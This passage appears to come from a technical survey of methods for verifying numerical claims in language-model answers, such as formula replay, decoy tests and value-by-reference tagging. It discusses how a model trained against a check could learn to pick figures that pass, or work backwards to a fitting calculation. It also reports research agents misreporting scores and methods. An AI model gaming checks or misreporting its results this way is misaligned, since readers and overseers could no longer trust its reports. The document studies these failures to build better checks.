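VeriFin accepted no answer that was known to be wrong. It also accepted more correct answers than a model judge did when Qwen3-30B answered the 600 questions built from company filings (304 versus 166). However, some of the samples are small. On another set, VeriFin accepted ten answers from each of the two weakest models, so the 95% confidence interval for its precision on each model's answers has a lower bound of 69.2%.

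The results look different when the answer model is strong. GPT-5.5 answered the same 600 questions, and the published rates imply that only three of its answers were wrong. VeriFin rejected all three but also rejected 37 correct answers, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were false alarms. The model judge accepted only one of the three wrong answers.

Hall and colleagues trace some false alarms to errors in setting up the calculation. In one case, the program treated the net value of property and equipment as the gross value and then subtracted depreciation again. Sign conventions caused other errors. Many abstentions occurred because the program couldn't connect the financial terms in the question with the necessary values, even though those values were in the evidence.

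### FinGround: formula templates

To check a computed figure such as a gross margin, FinGround (Guo et al.) infers the formula from the claim by selecting one of 47 financial formula templates. It then takes the inputs from table cells and recalculates the result with a tolerance of 0.5%. The template prevents the model from inventing its own definition of gross margin. But if FinGround selects the wrong template or table cell, it still calculates a precise figure, but for something other than what the claim describes.

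In the test data, 28.4% of computed figures were wrong or unsupported, the highest rate among six types of claim. FinGround's F1 score on these figures, which combines precision and recall, was 90.2%, compared with 71.3% for SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares several answers from the same model. In a separate test on 200 computed claims from the same data, FinGround caught every error and scored 98.5%. Guo and colleagues don't explain the gap between FinGround's two scores, so the lower one is safer to rely on.

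Small errors were harder to detect. FinGround's recall fell to 71.4% on 50 claims whose wrong values were within 5% of the true ones. Adding numerical thresholds raised the share caught to 89% and the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. The 0.5% tolerance is wide for a total. If it is relative, it allows an error of up to $311 million in Apple's operating expenses, so "$62.4 billion" would pass even though the correct rounding is $62.2 billion.

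Recalculating a figure also requires retrieving its inputs. In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts reported 27 errors that FinGround had missed. More than half involved computed figures whose inputs were not in the retrieved passages.

### How rounding spreads

A derived figure can include a rounding error from each input, whereas a copied figure has only one. Rounding *n* values to the nearest unit can change each by up to half a unit, so their total may be off by up to *n*/2 units. The regional sales have one decimal, so the unit is 0.1 and their total may be off by up to 0.2. If the company adds its unrounded sales and publishes a total of 1,255.7, the half-unit rule will reject that total because the rounded regional sales add up to 1,255.6, although both totals can be correct.

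For 20 values, the largest possible error is 10 units, but errors in opposite directions usually cancel partly. If the errors are independent and evenly spread, the standard deviation of the total's error is √(*n*/12), or about 1.3 units for 20 values. A tolerance of 10 units never rejects a correct total, but it also accepts many wrong ones. A tolerance of 2.6 units would reject about one correct total in twenty. The largest possible error in the mean is only half a unit, because the total's error is divided by *n*.

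XBRL International maintains the tagging standard used in company filings, and its *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* handles rounding with intervals. A printed 12, for example, stands for any value from 11.5 to 12.5. A checking program adds the intervals of the inputs and tests whether the result overlaps the interval of the printed total. XBRL International finalised this version of the standard in February 2023.

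For Apple's two expense lines, the interval rule would accept a total of 62,150, 62,151 or 62,152. VeriFin allows only half of the filing's last unit, here $0.5 million, regardless of how many lines it adds, so it would reject a printed total of 62,152 even if the model had copied it correctly. The wider interval is appropriate only when the total may come from more precise data. If the model itself added the tool values, a tolerance of half a unit in the claim's last digit is enough.

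Percentages are more sensitive because they often depend on a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose that North sold 398.2 in the previous quarter and 412.6 in this one, an increase of 3.6%. If a report rounds these to 398 and 413, the increase becomes 3.8%. For a starting value *a* and a later value *b*, both positive and rounded to the nearest unit, the true change lies between

(*b* − ½)/(*a* + ½) − 1 and (*b* + ½)/(*a* − ½) − 1

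If both figures have been rounded to whole numbers, a rise from 398 to 413 is an increase of between 3.5% and 4.0%. A rise from 3 to 4 could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, so the apparent increase of 33% is almost meaningless.

An example from Guo and colleagues shows how rounded inputs affect a check. A company's operating income rose from $10.8 billion to $12.1 billion, and its revenue from $49.1 billion to $52.3 billion. FinGround changed a claim that the operating margin had improved by 3.2 percentage points to 1.2 points. Guo and colleagues count this as an error because they give the correct result as 1.1. The printed inputs give 1.14 points, but because they are rounded, the actual improvement could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.4 points. That range includes 1.2 but excludes the original 3.2. A program should recalculate from more precise values where the filing has them, and otherwise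 report the range.

### Averages, missing rows and filters

An average of percentages usually differs from the percentage for the whole. Suppose that a tool also returned profit margins of 30% for North, 20% for South, 25% for East and 10% for West. Their simple average is 21.25%. The margin for the whole company has to give more weight to regions with more sales:

Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> = 289.58 / 1,255.6 = 23.1%

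Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a region's margin and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> its sales. "The company's margin" must be the weighted average, while "the average regional margin" could also mean the simple one. A search that tries both averages for either phrase will accept the simple average as the company's margin, which is wrong. The same error can occur with averages of averages, such as the mean order value across regions with different numbers of orders.

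**Missing rows** change both the sum and the divisor. Qlik, which makes data-analysis software, documents an averaging function that ignores missing values and two counting functions, one that excludes them and one that includes them. If West's figure were missing, the averaging function would give 350.6 for the other three regions. Dividing their sum by a count that includes West would give 263.0. Replay would confirm either number, but neither is the average of all four regions, so the answer has to state that West is missing.

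A program can detect some omissions by comparing the rows in a calculation with the rows the tool returned. *EpiNarrate* includes a related test that lists the table rows the model never cited anywhere in a summary. If the tool never returned West, the program needs another source, such as the company's list of regions, to detect the missing row.

**Filters** should come from the claim's wording. "The regions above $300 thousand sold $764.0 thousand together" is correct, because only North and East are above that limit. A program that tries every subset would also accept "the two largest regions sold $616.3 thousand", even though that is the sum for North and West. AggChecker can't express the $300 thousand limit, because its conditions can test whether a field equals a value but not whether it exceeds that value. The filter also determines the denominator of a share. North accounts for 32.9%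 of all sales, but 54.0% of sales in the two regions above the limit.

### The sales figures, checked both ways

The table applies restricted search and replay to the original four sales values.

| Claim | What search computes | What the model states for replay |
|---|---|---|
| All regions together sold $1,255.6 thousand | The sum of the sales column: 1,255.6 | The four rows and their sum |
| The average region sold $313.9 thousand | The mean of the column: 313.9 | The same sum, divided by four |
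| North accounted for 32.9% of sales | Each value divided by the column sum: 32.9%, 22.9%, 28.0% and 16.2% | North's row divided by the sum of all four |

All three claims pass both checks. If the answer gives 1,051.9 as the total, restricted search rejects it because that search computes only the sum of the whole column. A search over all subsets accepts it as the sum of North, South and East. Replay also confirms the sum, but a completeness test can detect that the model's expression uses only three of the four rows.

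Derived figures need a binding as much as copied ones do. Suppose the answer gives East's share as 22.9%, which is South's share. Search finds this number among the four shares, so the program must check that the region in the claim matches the region in the numerator. In replay, if the model cites South's row, the row's label shows the mistake. If it cites East's row, the recalculation gives 28.0% and the claim fails.

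East's 28.0% share of sales also equals the invented profit margin in the original answer, so a search that ignored the words "profit margin" would trace the margin to that share.

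## How invented figures can match an aggregate by chance

The invented profit margin of 28% passes a search for percentages because East's share of total sales is 27.99%. This is a chance match, in which a wrong number happens to match a tool value or a figure derived from tool values. Such matches are common, though this one may look like bad luck because the pool has only four sales figures.

A program can divide each sales figure by the total, divide the smaller of two figures by the larger, and calculate the percentage decrease or increase between any two. Rounded to whole percentages, the results between 1% and 99% are:

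| Calculation | Results (%) |
|---|---|
| Share of total sales | 16, 23, 28, 33 |
| Smaller figure divided by larger | 49, 58, 70, 71, 82, 85 |
| Decrease from larger to smaller | 15, 18, 29, 30, 42, 51 |
| Increase from smaller to larger | 17, 22, 41, 43, 73 |

The sixth increase, from West to North, is 103%, which is outside the range. No number appears twice, so 21 of the 99 whole percentages match something. If a model picked a margin at random from 1% to 99%, this check would accept it about one time in five.

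Each further operation the program tries adds to the list of percentages it accepts. A summary might reasonably mention that the two largest regions made 61% of sales. If the program allows for this by also trying the combined share of two or three regions, it accepts eight more percentages: 39, 44, 56, 61, 67, 72, 77 and 84. Trying the difference in percentage points between two regions' shares adds 5, 7, 10 and 12. The program then accepts 33 of the 99, or one in three.

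### Estimating the number of chance matches

Suppose that a check compares a claim *v* with *K* candidates, which can be tool values or derived figures, and accepts any difference up to the tolerance δ. A candidate matches if it lies between *v* − δ and *v* + δ, an interval of width 2δ. Let *f*(*v*) be the density of the candidates near *v*, meaning the share of them per unit of the scale. The probability that any one candidate falls in the interval is then about 2δ*f*(*v*), and the expected number of chance matches is

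*m* = 2δ*Kf*(*v*)

If the candidates are independent of one another and of the claim, the probability that all of them miss the interval is (1 − 2δ*f*(*v*))<sup>*K*</sup>. When 2δ*f*(*v*) is small, this is close to exp(−*m*). The probability of at least one chance match is therefore

*P* ≈ 1 − exp(−2δ*Kf*(*v*))

For the sales figures, δ is half a percentage point and *K* is 21. If the candidates are spread evenly over the 99 percentages, *f* is 1/99, so *m* is 0.21 and *P* is 19%. The true share is slightly higher, at 21%, because the 21 results are all different, whereas a few independent candidates would usually coincide.

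The expected number of false matches is easy to confuse with the probability of getting at least one. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) separates the two for registries used to recognise images, audio and video. If a registry holds *N* files and each has a false-match probability *p*, one search produces *Np* false matches on average, and the probability of at least one is no higher than min(1, *Np*). By this bound, a registry of ten million files needs a *p* of at most one in a billion to guarantee a probability of no more than 1%. When an invented figure is a whole percentage and each candidate aggregate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, *p* is about one in a hundred, so a handful of candidates can raise the probability of a chance match to several percent.

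A chance match becomes less likely with more digits and more likely with a larger pool. Without the increases, which can exceed 100%, *n* positive tool values give *n* shares, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ratios and the same number of decreases, for a total of *n*² candidates between 0% and 100%. The table shows *P* for an invented percentage if the candidates are evenly spread over that range.

| Tool values | Candidates | Claim such as 28% | Claim such as 28.3% | Claim such as 28.31% |
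|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 63% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 400 | 98% | 33% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

One more decimal place divides both the tolerance and the expected number of matches by ten. Ten times as many tool values multiply the expected number of matches by a hundred, because most of the candidates come from pairs. An extra digit is therefore a good defence for a small table but a weak one for a long filing. In the sales data, 21 of the 990 percentages from 1.0 to 99.9 match one of the original four calculations. The program would reject an invented margin of 28.3% but still accept 28.0%.

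### Clusters, round numbers and repeated values

Candidate results are rarely spread evenly. Seven of the 21 whole percentages from 18 to 38 match a result from the sales data, so an invented margin in that range has a one in three chance of passing. None of the 14 whole percentages from 86 to 99 match a result.

Plausible invented figures tend to fall where real values are dense. Suppose an agent's files contain 200 accuracies and its paper includes an invented one with three decimals. If the 200 values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the invented figure would have an 18% chance of matching one of them. If they all lie between 0.80 and 0.90 and the invented figure does too, the density is ten times as high and the chance rises to 86%. Round numbers have a similar effect. Targets, budgets and thresholds are often multiples of 5 or 10, and if a model also tends to invent such numbers, matches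 will be more frequent than the formula predicts.

Candidates also depend on one another. A ratio and the decrease for the same pair of values always add up to 100%, so the program can't obtain 49% without also obtaining 51%. If ten tool outputs repeat the same total, those ten entries in the pool provide only one opportunity for a match, so *K* should count distinct values. Dependence makes the exponential formula unreliable, but it doesn't affect the expected number of matches, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent.

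Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, recover the data behind published charts and derive a related bound on the probability that two unrelated datasets agree by chance. If each dataset has *n* points and each coordinate carries *b* bits, the probability that all the points agree is at most 2<sup>−2*nb*</sup>. For 20 points and 10 bits per coordinate, that is about 10<sup>−120</sup>. The probability that at least one point agrees is much higher and grows with *n*.

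Value matching uses the weaker of those two tests, since a claim passes if any of its *K* candidates agrees. In Sun and Xiao's terms, a whole percentage from 1 to 99 carries at most 6.6 bits, and each further digit adds 3.3. They also exclude integers, series with few distinct values and other regular sequences before drawing conclusions, because two charts whose axes both run from 1 to 10 need not share any data. For the same reason, a match on a one-digit number is weak evidence of provenance. A provenance check can use the stronger test when an answer reproduces a whole table row, because five figures are unlikely to match five cells of one row in the right order by coincidence.

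### How often wrong numbers match in practice

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured chance matches in their study of research papers by AI agents. They used decoys, which are deliberately wrong numbers used to test how often a check accepts a false figure. For each of 1,351 claims with at least two significant digits, they raised the number by seven units of its last digit, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, and searched the agent's files for the result. About 88% of the decoys matched a value there.

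The program did no arithmetic in this test. The files contained so many numbers that almost any figure of ordinary precision was among them. If the exponential formula holds for each claim, a match rate of 88% implies at least two chance matches per decoy on average. When the program ignored bulk data such as long lists, the rate fell to 71.7%, which is still far too high for a match to be good evidence.

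These decoys are close to figures that the agents had reported, so they fall where the agents' results are probably dense. An invented number further away might match less often. The measurement is still relevant to the errors that are hardest to notice, because a convincing invented number also has to be close to real results.

### The decoy test

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also use decoys to decide about individual claims. If wrong numbers near the claim find equally good support in the files, then the support for the claim is weak evidence. The test has five steps:

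1. Keep the words around the claim and shift its number by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of the last digit, both up and down. For 0.4583, the ten decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. Drop any decoy whose sign differs from the claim's.
2. Find the tool values that match each decoy, leaving out bulk data.
3. Give each decoy the highest context score among its matches, or zero if it has none. The context score measures how many words the claim shares with a value's label.
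4. Count the decoys that score at least as high as the claim, and call this number *c*.
5. Calculate *p* = (1 + *c*)/(1 + 10), and certify the claim only if *p* is at most 0.1 and its own score is at least 0.12.

This *p* is based on the claim's rank among the eleven scores. If no decoy equals or beats the claim, *p* is 1/11, or 0.09. If one does, *p* rises to 2/11, or 0.18, and the claim fails. A wrong number that is no more likely than its decoys to score highest has at most a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten.

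The test needs no assumption about how the data are distributed, because the decoys sample how densely the data are packed around the claimed figure. A simplified version ignores the words and counts only whether a number matches one of the 21 results. For the margin of 28%, the decoys are 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38. Three of them (18, 22 and 30) also match, so *p* is 4/11, or 0.36, and the margin fails. This simplified test reduces the number of percentages accepted, out of all 99, from 21 to five: 42, 58, 70, 82 and 85.

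It would also reject the correct statement that East made 28% of sales, because the same three decoys match. The context score can prevent this, because the label for East's share fits that statement better than the labels of the calculations that give 18%, 22% and 30%. The label for East's share doesn't fit a sentence about profit margins.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured false acceptance using the decoy seven units above each claim, which the test itself never uses. The table compares this measure with the results on the 211 numbers that annotators labelled by hand.

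| Rule | Decoys accepted | Traceable numbers among those accepted | Share of all traceable numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value match | 87.4% | 158 of 208 | 100% |
| Value match without bulk data | 71.7% | 158 of 206 | 100% |
| Context score, no decoy test | 18.9% | 95 of 103 | 60% |
| Decoy test, no minimum score | 3.8% | 104 of 120 | 66% |
| Context score and decoy test | 1.3% | 78 of 85 | 49% |

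Adding the decoy test to the context score cuts false acceptance from 18.9% to 1.3%. But recall falls from 60% to 49%, or from 54% to 35% when Alfaqeeh and colleagues weight the sample to represent all claims. With the test, the checker certified 18 fewer of the labelled numbers. Annotators had traced 17 of those 18 to the right result, and precision stayed at 92%.

The two measures disagree because they contain different errors. The decoy test is designed to detect numbers that no experiment produced, which were rare in the labelled sample. Most unsupported numbers in the sample were real results with the wrong description, which the test isn't designed to detect. Suppose a paper contains 90 traceable figures and ten invented ones that behave like decoys. At the weighted rates, the context score alone would certify about 49 of the traceable figures and two of the invented ones. With the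 decoy test, the checker would certify about 32 traceable figures, and it would certify an invented one in roughly one such paper out of eight. Whether the decoy test is worth using depends on how often the model invents results and how much harm an invented figure would do.

The decoy test works least well on tables with many similar results. If a file lists accuracies of 0.841, 0.843 and 0.845 under nearly identical labels, the decoys for 0.843 include the other two, which score as well as the true value. A system can relax the test by allowing one decoy to match or exceed the true value's score. In the final test on new papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues used this relaxed test with no minimum score, which raised weighted recall from 34% to 55% but lowered precision from 95% to 89%. The share of decoys accepted rose to 8.7%.

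### One page or the whole filing

The size of the pool matters just as much for company filings, according to Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (July 2026). The organisation published the study on its own website without peer review, but the code is public. The study uses FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with reference answers and the page that supports each one. The FinanceBench release also includes 2,400 answers from 16 model configurations, which each attempted 150 questions. Human reviewers marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal.

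Tesseract Academy wrote a fixed program that receives the question, the answer and the filing, but not the reference answer. The program flags an answer if its figure doesn't appear in the evidence. The main comparison varies only how much of the filing counts as evidence. It covers 1,617 answers that gave a figure, 31.2% of which were wrong.

| Evidence | Distinct numbers (median) | Answers flagged | Wrong answers among those flagged | Share of all wrong answers flagged |
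|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page that FinanceBench cites | 69 | 39.5% | 45.5% | 57.4% |
| The whole filing | 1,270 | 4.1% | 27.3% | 3.6% |

The program's recall, the share of wrong answers that it flags, fell from 57.4% to 3.6% when the evidence grew from one page to the whole filing. With the whole filing as evidence, a flagged answer was less likely to be wrong than an answer picked at random, so withholding the flagged answers lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 68.6%. With the single page, withholding them raised accuracy to 78.0%.

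Tesseract Academy attributes the fall to coincidence, but the comparison can't separate coincidence from misattribution. If a model reports last year's revenue as this year's, the wrong figure may well appear elsewhere in the filing because the model copied it from there. The chance-match formula also predicts a steeper fall than the one observed. On the cited page, 42.6% of wrong figures had a match, which corresponds to an *m* of about 0.56. The whole filing has 18 times as many numbers, which would raise *m* to about 10 and leave almost no wrong figures unmatched. But 3.6% remained unmatched, perhaps because some wrong figures have too many digits to match by chance, even in a long filing.

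The 57.4% would be hard to reach in a deployed system, because human annotators chose the supporting pages in FinanceBench, whereas a working system has to rely on whatever its search returns. Tesseract Academy recommends limiting the check to the retrieved passage, but its main comparison doesn't test that. More than half of the flags were false alarms, many of them probably on derived figures. Of 51 questions with a numeric reference answer, 32 had an answer that does not appear in the cited evidence because it has to be calculated. The 16 configurations answered the same questions, so the 1,617 answers contain less information than 1,617 independent answers would. But the pattern held across models, with recall on the cited page between 31% and 79% in every configuration.

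One way to avoid the false alarms is to accept a figure if some calculation over the numbers on the page produces it. Tesseract Academy tried this on the 638 answers whose figure was missing from the cited page. The program found a calculation for 629 of them, and 45.8% of those 629 were wrong. A page with 69 numbers yields 2,346 differences and 4,692 ratios, so most figures will have a match, as the formula predicts. Tesseract Academy calls the search "anti-informative" because only two of the nine answers without a match (22.2%) were wrong, but nine answers are too few to support that conclusion.

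The same problem arises when researchers train models to answer questions about text. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, and many of the questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The dataset gives each answer but not the calculation behind it, so researchers search for calculations that produce the answer. This search can also find calculations that reach the right number for the wrong reason. Finding a calculation that produces a number therefore shows little about where the number came from, even if the number is correct.

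### Accidental matches and chosen ones

The chance-match formula assumes that the model picks its invented figure without regard to the check. This fails if the system sends a rejected answer back to the model until it passes. With 21 acceptable percentages out of 99, a model that invents a new margin each time has a 70% chance of passing within five attempts. Training could have a stronger effect, because a model rewarded for passing the check might learn to choose figures that some calculation supports, whether or not they fit the sentence. Tesseract Academy and Alfaqeeh et al. both tested finished answers, not models trained against their checks, so their error rates don't apply to this case.

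Some remedies reduce only accidental matches, while others also restrict a model that chooses its figures.

| Remedy | Effect on accidental matches | Effect on a model that picks passing figures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations | Fewer candidates; with shares alone, 4 of 99 percentages match | Leaves it fewer figures to pick from | Correct figures from other operations look untraced |
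| Same-column rule | Fewer pairs of values to combine | Leaves it fewer figures to pick from | Misses valid calculations across columns, such as profit divided by sales |
| More digits | Each digit divides expected matches by ten | None, since it can copy every digit | Harder to read |
| Decoy test | Rejects matches in dense parts of the data | Little, since it can pick an isolated value | Loses correct figures in dense tables |
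| Replay of the model's own calculation | Tests one calculation instead of many | Little, since it can supply a calculation that fits | The model has to record its work |
| Binding | Compares the claim only with values that have the right meaning | Stops it wherever the program identifies the meaning correctly | Needs good labels and rules |
| Replay with an independent formula | Tests one calculation with inputs of the right meaning | Stops it wherever the formula and inputs are right | More abstentions and false alarms |

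Combining only values from the same column excludes the most pairs in wide tables. A table with 20 rows and ten columns contains 200 values and 19,900 pairs, but only 1,900 of those pairs are within a single column. If the claim's wording identifies the column, 190 remain. Limits of this kind are often used to reduce computation. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) describes a model trained on DROP that searches for sums and differences of at most three numbers because the search space grows exponentially. In a provenance check, such a limit is useful even when computation is not a concern, because it reduces chance matches.

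The model can give the checker a figure with two more decimals than the reader will see, and the program can round it after the check so that the answer stays easy to read. A real calculation already produces these extra digits, so requiring them makes an invented figure less likely to match by chance without adding work.

Replay prevents most accidental matches because the model has to name its calculation, and a made-up number won't match the calculation's result. A small part of the FinanceBench study supports this: answers containing arithmetic that didn't produce the stated result were wrong in 20 of about 22 cases, though these made up only 4% of all errors. Replay gives little protection against a model that works backwards from the number. Such a model can divide 351.4 by 1,255.6, call the result a profit margin, and pass.

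VeriFin, by Hall and colleagues, prevents this because it takes its formula and most of its inputs from sources other than the answer. The one exception is that the model's own figure can slightly influence the evidence when neither the company's own declarations nor VeriFin's list of financial concepts identifies an input. The program then matches words in the labels and compares the value it finds with the model's figure to judge whether that value is plausible.

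If an invented number matches the tool value and its binding (entity, quantity, period, unit and scope) also agrees, the number is correct by luck. The remaining risk comes from mistakes in the binding check. The scorer that Zhu and colleagues built passed some wrong bindings, and a model trained against such a check could learn to produce more of them.

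## Having the model state the source of each figure

The checks described so far take a finished answer and search for a tool value or calculation that could have produced each number. A system can avoid this search by having the model state the source of each number as it writes. The model can write each number with a pointer to a tool result, and a program then checks the number against that result. Alternatively, the model can write only the pointer, and a program inserts the value.

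If the model cites the retrieved value behind each figure, a checker can compare the figure with that value alone instead of with hundreds, so a wrong figure rarely matches by coincidence. But the model can cite the wrong result or write a figure without citing a source.

### Inserting values by reference

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, an early system that inserts the values. The model receives data in JSON and writes its answer as a template, with a field name in double curly brackets wherever a value belongs. In the sales answer, it would write `{{ rows[0].sales }}` instead of 412.6. A parser then replaces each reference with the field's value, and the reader can hover over a number to see where it came from. Templates can also contain arithmetic, so the model can write a total as a sum of fields.

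Older report-writing programs also filled in templates, but people had to write the templates for each kind of data. In SymGen, the model writes a new template for every answer.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested the references on summaries of 20 basketball games. Game statistics are a hard case because several players can have the same number of points or rebounds. Three of the researchers judged that 99.77% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 99.52% of those from GPT-4 pointed to the field that the sentence was about. For comparison, a program searched the finished text for each field's value and linked every occurrence to that field. Only 35.40% of its links were correct for GPT-3.5 and 46.10% for GPT-4. This search ignored the surrounding words, so a method such as the context score would probably do better. Even so, the gap shows that much of the information about a number's source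 is lost when only the text remains.

The accuracy figures cover only the references that the models wrote. A model can still type a number as ordinary text, which the parser leaves unchanged. If a reference points to a field that doesn't exist, the parser prints "undefined", and a badly formed template can make the whole answer unreadable. Depending on the model and task, up to 4% of answers had at least one such error. The basketball summaries were also slightly less similar to human-written ones than ordinary model summaries were. However, people needed 20% less time on average to check an answer.

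Having the parser insert values prevents miscopying, but the agents in NumTrace chose the wrong figure far more often than they miscopied one. For example, if the model writes "East came second" but references South's sales, `rows[1].sales`, the parser inserts South's 287.9.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers, step by step

In Proof-Carrying Numbers, which Solatorio developed at the World Bank, the model itself writes the number and adds a tag. Solatorio's example is a question about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024.

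1. **Claim record.** The retrieval tool returns each data point as a record ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, *v*\*, *u*, *m*⟩, where *v*\* is the value, *u* the unit and *m* other information, such as the version of the dataset. Despite its name, a claim record describes the tool's data, not the model's answer. In the example, record 0328 gives growth of 5.69201612823412%.
2. **Tagged token.** The system prompt tells the model to put every number from a tool inside a tag with the record's identifier. The model writes `<claim id="0328">5.69</claim>`. Solatorio calls a number without a tag "bare".
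3. **Verifier.** A fixed program finds each tag, looks up its identifier among the records and compares the two values. A policy sets the matching rule, such as exact equality or rounding to one decimal.
4. **Display mark.** The interface puts a mark next to each number that passes and shows the source when the reader hovers over it. A number that fails gets a warning, and a bare number gets nothing.

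The policy in this example requires exact equality, so the reader sees a warning next to 5.69 even though the model rounded correctly. If a tool returns 14 decimals, the policy has to allow rounding.

The verifier is part of the program that displays the answer, so the model can't produce the real mark by typing a tick or the word "verified". A reader could still mistake a typed tick for the real mark. Solatorio's sample code removes existing marks only inside tags, so the interface also has to handle marks that the model types next to untagged numbers.

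### What the proofs establish

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. Three of them matter most to a reader:

- **Soundness:** if a number has the mark, it matches a record under the policy.
- **Fail-closed behaviour:** a number never gets the mark if it has no tag, if its tag names an unknown record, or if the values don't match.
- **Monotonicity:** a stricter policy can remove marks but can't add any.

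The first two follow from how the verifier works. It treats every number as unverified until both the lookup and the comparison have succeeded. The third holds because any match that a stricter policy accepts is also acceptable under the looser one. The proofs are therefore short and need no assumptions about the model. They would hold even for a model that tagged nothing, since no number would then have a mark.

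The soundness theorem requires only that the number match some record, which an ordinary value match could also establish. The sample code is stricter because it looks up the record named in the tag. Other implementations should do the same, or a number tagged with one record could pass because it equals the value in another.

Monotonicity depends on what counts as a stricter policy. If a policy is a list of permitted matching modes, removing a mode can only remove marks. But rounding to one decimal isn't always stricter than rounding to whole numbers. If the answer gives 5.5 and the record contains 5.46, both round to 5.5 at one decimal, so the number passes. At whole numbers, they round to 6 and 5, so it fails. Solatorio suggests offering users presets such as "strict" and "approximate" and states that relaxing a policy can't remove a mark. This is true only if each looser preset includes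 every mode of the stricter ones.

As an extension, data providers can sign their records cryptographically. The verifier can then detect any later changes to a record, but a signature doesn't show that the provider's figure was right.

### Untagged numbers and misplaced tags

The sales answer shows what the mark leaves open. Suppose that each of the four rows has a claim record and the model tags the two figures that it copied:

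| Claim | Tag | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| North sold $412.6 thousand | North's record | Mark, correctly |
| East sold $287.9 thousand | South's record | Mark, although the claim is wrong |
| All regions sold $1,255.6 thousand | None, because no record contains the total | No mark, although the claim is correct |
| The profit margin was 28% | None | No mark |

The figure given for East passes because the verifier compares 287.9 with South's record and does not check the sentence around it. Readers can find the mistake by hovering over the number, but they have little reason to look when it is marked as verified. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee for the whole statement.

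The reader can't tell the correct total from the invented margin. Solatorio leaves totals, ratios and other derived figures to future work and suggests verifying them with fixed functions over the records. If the model also stated its calculation, the program could rerun it and mark the total.

The protocol's value depends on how reliably models write tags, since a model that tags few numbers leaves most of the answer unmarked. Solatorio's paper includes proofs and sample code but no measured tagging rates. It reports only that models in early experiments wrote tags with "reasonable recall" after prompting or light training. The measurements published with several later designs test those designs' own checks, not his protocol.

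### Pointing to a log line or a list of permitted numbers

ScientistOne, an automated research system that Meng and colleagues built at Google, starts a paper with an outline that tags every factual claim with its source, such as a line in the experiment log or an entry in a score file. A program checks that each source exists and that the main score matches the best run. A language model looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and another step revises the outline. The system writes the paper only after these steps, using the outline and the verified numbers.

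Numbers can still change when a model rewrites a sentence, so a second program compares the draft with the tagged sources. A model then corrects or deletes the sentences that fail this check and removes all the tags. Unlike with Proof-Carrying Numbers, readers of the finished paper therefore can't trace a figure back to its source.

Meng and colleagues define the claim provenance rate as the share of numerical claims that match their source. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 claims (98.1%) were within 5% of a number on the log line they cited. The researchers inspected the 12 failures and found at most four real mismatches. Most of the others came from the extraction errors described earlier. Meng and colleagues therefore estimate a corrected rate of about 99%.

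This correction accounts for claims that wrongly failed but not for claims that wrongly passed, such as miscopied scores within the 5% tolerance. The rate also doesn't cover a paper's description of its method. One of the 15 papers described a solver that used a language model to guide its search, but the submitted code was a fixed routing method that never called one.

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, allows no tolerance at all. In his test, an optimisation program chose credit cards for a customer, and a language model explained the choice in a list of claims. For each claim, the model had to declare which evidence records, names and numbers it used. A program then checked four things:

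- The cited records exist.
- The names are on a list of permitted names.
- Each declared number is identical, character for character, to an entry on a list of permitted numbers. The program also accepts 0, 1, 2 and 3 everywhere.
- The cited record is of the right type. For example, a claim that justifies a card's fee must cite a record that compares the fee with the card's benefits.

If a claim failed, the model received the error messages and wrote a new list. The table gives the numerical errors in 150 explanations from each model.

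| Model | Before repair | After one repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 388 | 97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 182 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1 |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The later figures are counts of failing claims, but Gupta doesn't state whether the earlier ones are counts of claims or of individual numbers. The published rates also imply that GPT-4o-mini wrote about a quarter fewer claims after repair and Llama about a fifth fewer, so there were fewer claims that could fail.

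Some of the errors were only differences in format. In one case, the program rejected a claim about $6,000 because the model had declared "6000.0" and the list contained "6000.00". Three people reviewed 25 claims, and all three accepted four that the program had rejected, mainly because of format differences.

A more serious weakness is that the list of permitted numbers covers the whole evidence, usually 80 to 110 entries. The program doesn't check that a number belongs to the cited record or to the named card. If the model attributed one card's earnings to another, the claim could pass all four checks. VERITYGATE therefore matches numbers by value alone, with zero tolerance, even though the model has declared its sources.

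The program also reads only the declarations, so a claim that contains a number passes if the model declares none. Proof-Carrying Numbers is safer here because it leaves an undeclared number unmarked.

Citing the right type of record was much harder for the models than copying numbers. After repair, 841 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's claims still failed, all of which broke the rule about record types. In a smaller rerun with all three models, 138 of 139 such failures cited a record of the wrong type. The failures were partly due to the first prompt, which didn't specify the type each claim needed. But the error messages included this requirement, and Claude still failed hundreds of times. A system that relies on pointers therefore has to check the choice of record as well as the number.

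### Naming the run and the calculation

An agent that runs many experiments produces many values for the same quantity, so a pointer has to identify the run. Meng and colleagues found that a paper by AI Scientist-v2, Sakana AI's research system, reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79. The reported score came from a different experiment, which tested the effect of changing one part of the method. Seven of the system's 12 tested papers failed the score check, and in four of them the writing model had taken the score from another stage of the search.

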